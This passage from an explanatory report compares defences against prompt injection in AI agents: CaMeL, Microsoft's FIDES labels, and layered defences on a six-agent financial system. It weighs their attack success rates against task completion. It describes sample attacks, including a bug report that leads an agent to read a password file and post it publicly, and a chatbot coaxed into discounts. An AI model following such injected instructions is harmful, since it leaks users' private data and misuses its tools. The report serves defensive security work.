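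But planning everything in advance makes an agent less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for the strongest two. Many tasks failed because they turned out, partway through, to need a step that wasn't in the agent's program. Others failed because one agent returned data for the wrong dates and the program continued anyway.

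The loss in completed tasks can be much larger. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a common test that places injections in the results of email, banking and similar tools. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system. The test ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

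A simpler defence in AgentDojo makes the model choose its tools before it reads any data, then disables all the others. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested it on the banking tasks with a DeepSeek model. The attack success rate fell from 4.3% to 0.0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. Few owners would accept that trade unless a single successful attack would do serious damage.

Even a design with a guarantee depends on correct software. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect ways untrusted data affects a value.

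### Microsoft's labels for agents

In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced FIDES, a protection of this kind for Microsoft Agent Framework. FIDES is an experimental feature of the framework's Python version that uses information-flow control for an agent's tools.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports. The tool that fetches a public report labels its text as untrusted and public. The conversation takes on the most restrictive label of anything the model has read. Before each tool runs, the framework checks whether the tool accepts this label. It might block a tool that changes files if the conversation is untrusted, or one that posts public comments if the conversation contains information that isn't public.

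Suppose an attacker writes a bug report to get the model to read a file of passwords and post them in a comment. The framework lets the model read the file but then treats the conversation as private. When the model tries to post the comment, the framework blocks it or asks a person whether to allow it, even if the model hasn't noticed the attack.

FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model by default and passes it to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the main model read even one bug report directly, the rest of the run would become untrusted and the agent could no longer change files.

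Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested the original research version of FIDES on AgentDojo. With suitable rules, it stopped every injection. Under such rules, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. Without the rules, attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES. Hiding text therefore mainly helps an agent complete more tasks under the rules, and doesn't replace them.

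Microsoft's announcement and documentation give different defaults for how FIDES treats output from a tool that the developer hasn't labelled. The announcement says the output is treated as trusted and public, while the documentation says untrusted and public. The documentation describes its version as failing closed, which is true for injections but not for leaks, because private records from an unlabelled tool would count as public. Developers should label every tool that returns private data and not rely on either default.

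### Four defences on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy added four defences to their six-agent financial system and repeated their attacks on all 14 routes. The system now signed each message between agents and recorded everyone who had contributed to it. It also checked messages at each agent's boundary for format, length and apparent instructions. Rules outside the model limited each agent to the tools its role needed, and a monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication.

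| Defence | Typed by the user | Tool results | Messages between agents | Attacks on the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the overall success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the rates in the table by the number of routes in each group also gives 31.2% before, but 3.2% after, so one of the published figures is probably wrong, though the improvement is large either way.

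Some of the results are hard to explain. The boundary checks were supposed to inspect every message entering or leaving an agent, yet they made no difference to attacks between agents. Signatures nearly eliminated those attacks, even though an agent following injected instructions can still sign its own messages. The record of contributors may have helped, but Paul and Nandy didn't test it separately.

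The researchers didn't adapt their attacks to the new defences or measure how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed. They report that the classifier in the boundary checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages, and that the defences added 225 milliseconds, or 4.7%, to a typical job.

Limiting tools by role didn't reduce the success rate of injections typed by users, but that rate doesn't measure how much damage an attack does. An agent that can't open the customer database does much less harm when an injection succeeds, and Paul and Nandy say that none of the attempts to gain extra privileges worked once the limits were in place.

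### When the visitor's question is the attack

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted, which is reasonable for someone who uses an assistant with their own email. On the data-analysis site, neither "trusted" nor "untrusted" works as a label for the visitor's question. Trusting it makes the request for a pineapple program legitimate, but if it is labeled untrusted and the executor refuses untrusted requests, the site can't answer anybody.

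Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that planning in advance doesn't prevent injections in the user's own prompt, because the plan comes from that prompt. Their context-minimisation pattern helps with part of the problem. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's words before the model writes its answer. The data-analysis site could likewise delete the question before the model describes a finished chart. That would make it harder for a visitor to get an embarrassing description, but the program would already have run.

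Their closest example to the site is an assistant that answers questions about a database by writing SQL and Python. They suggest having the model write the code without reading any of the data, and running the Python in a sandbox with only the connections it needs. On the data-analysis site, the executor would send its results straight to the visitor instead of back to the model, so text in a supplier's cell could never reach the model. Without seeing the results, the model couldn't check its answer or correct an error, although the application could safely tell it the type of error and the line number.

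The code writer would still need the column headings, which also come from the supplier. The application could replace them with neutral names such as "column 1" and let the visitor choose the columns from a menu. This is clumsier than typing a question, and an owner might decide it isn't worth the trouble if the container holds only that visitor's file.

These changes protect an honest visitor from a supplier. Against a hostile visitor, the owner has to rely on the sandbox, the absence of secrets and the limits on computing time, which work the same way no matter who wrote the request.
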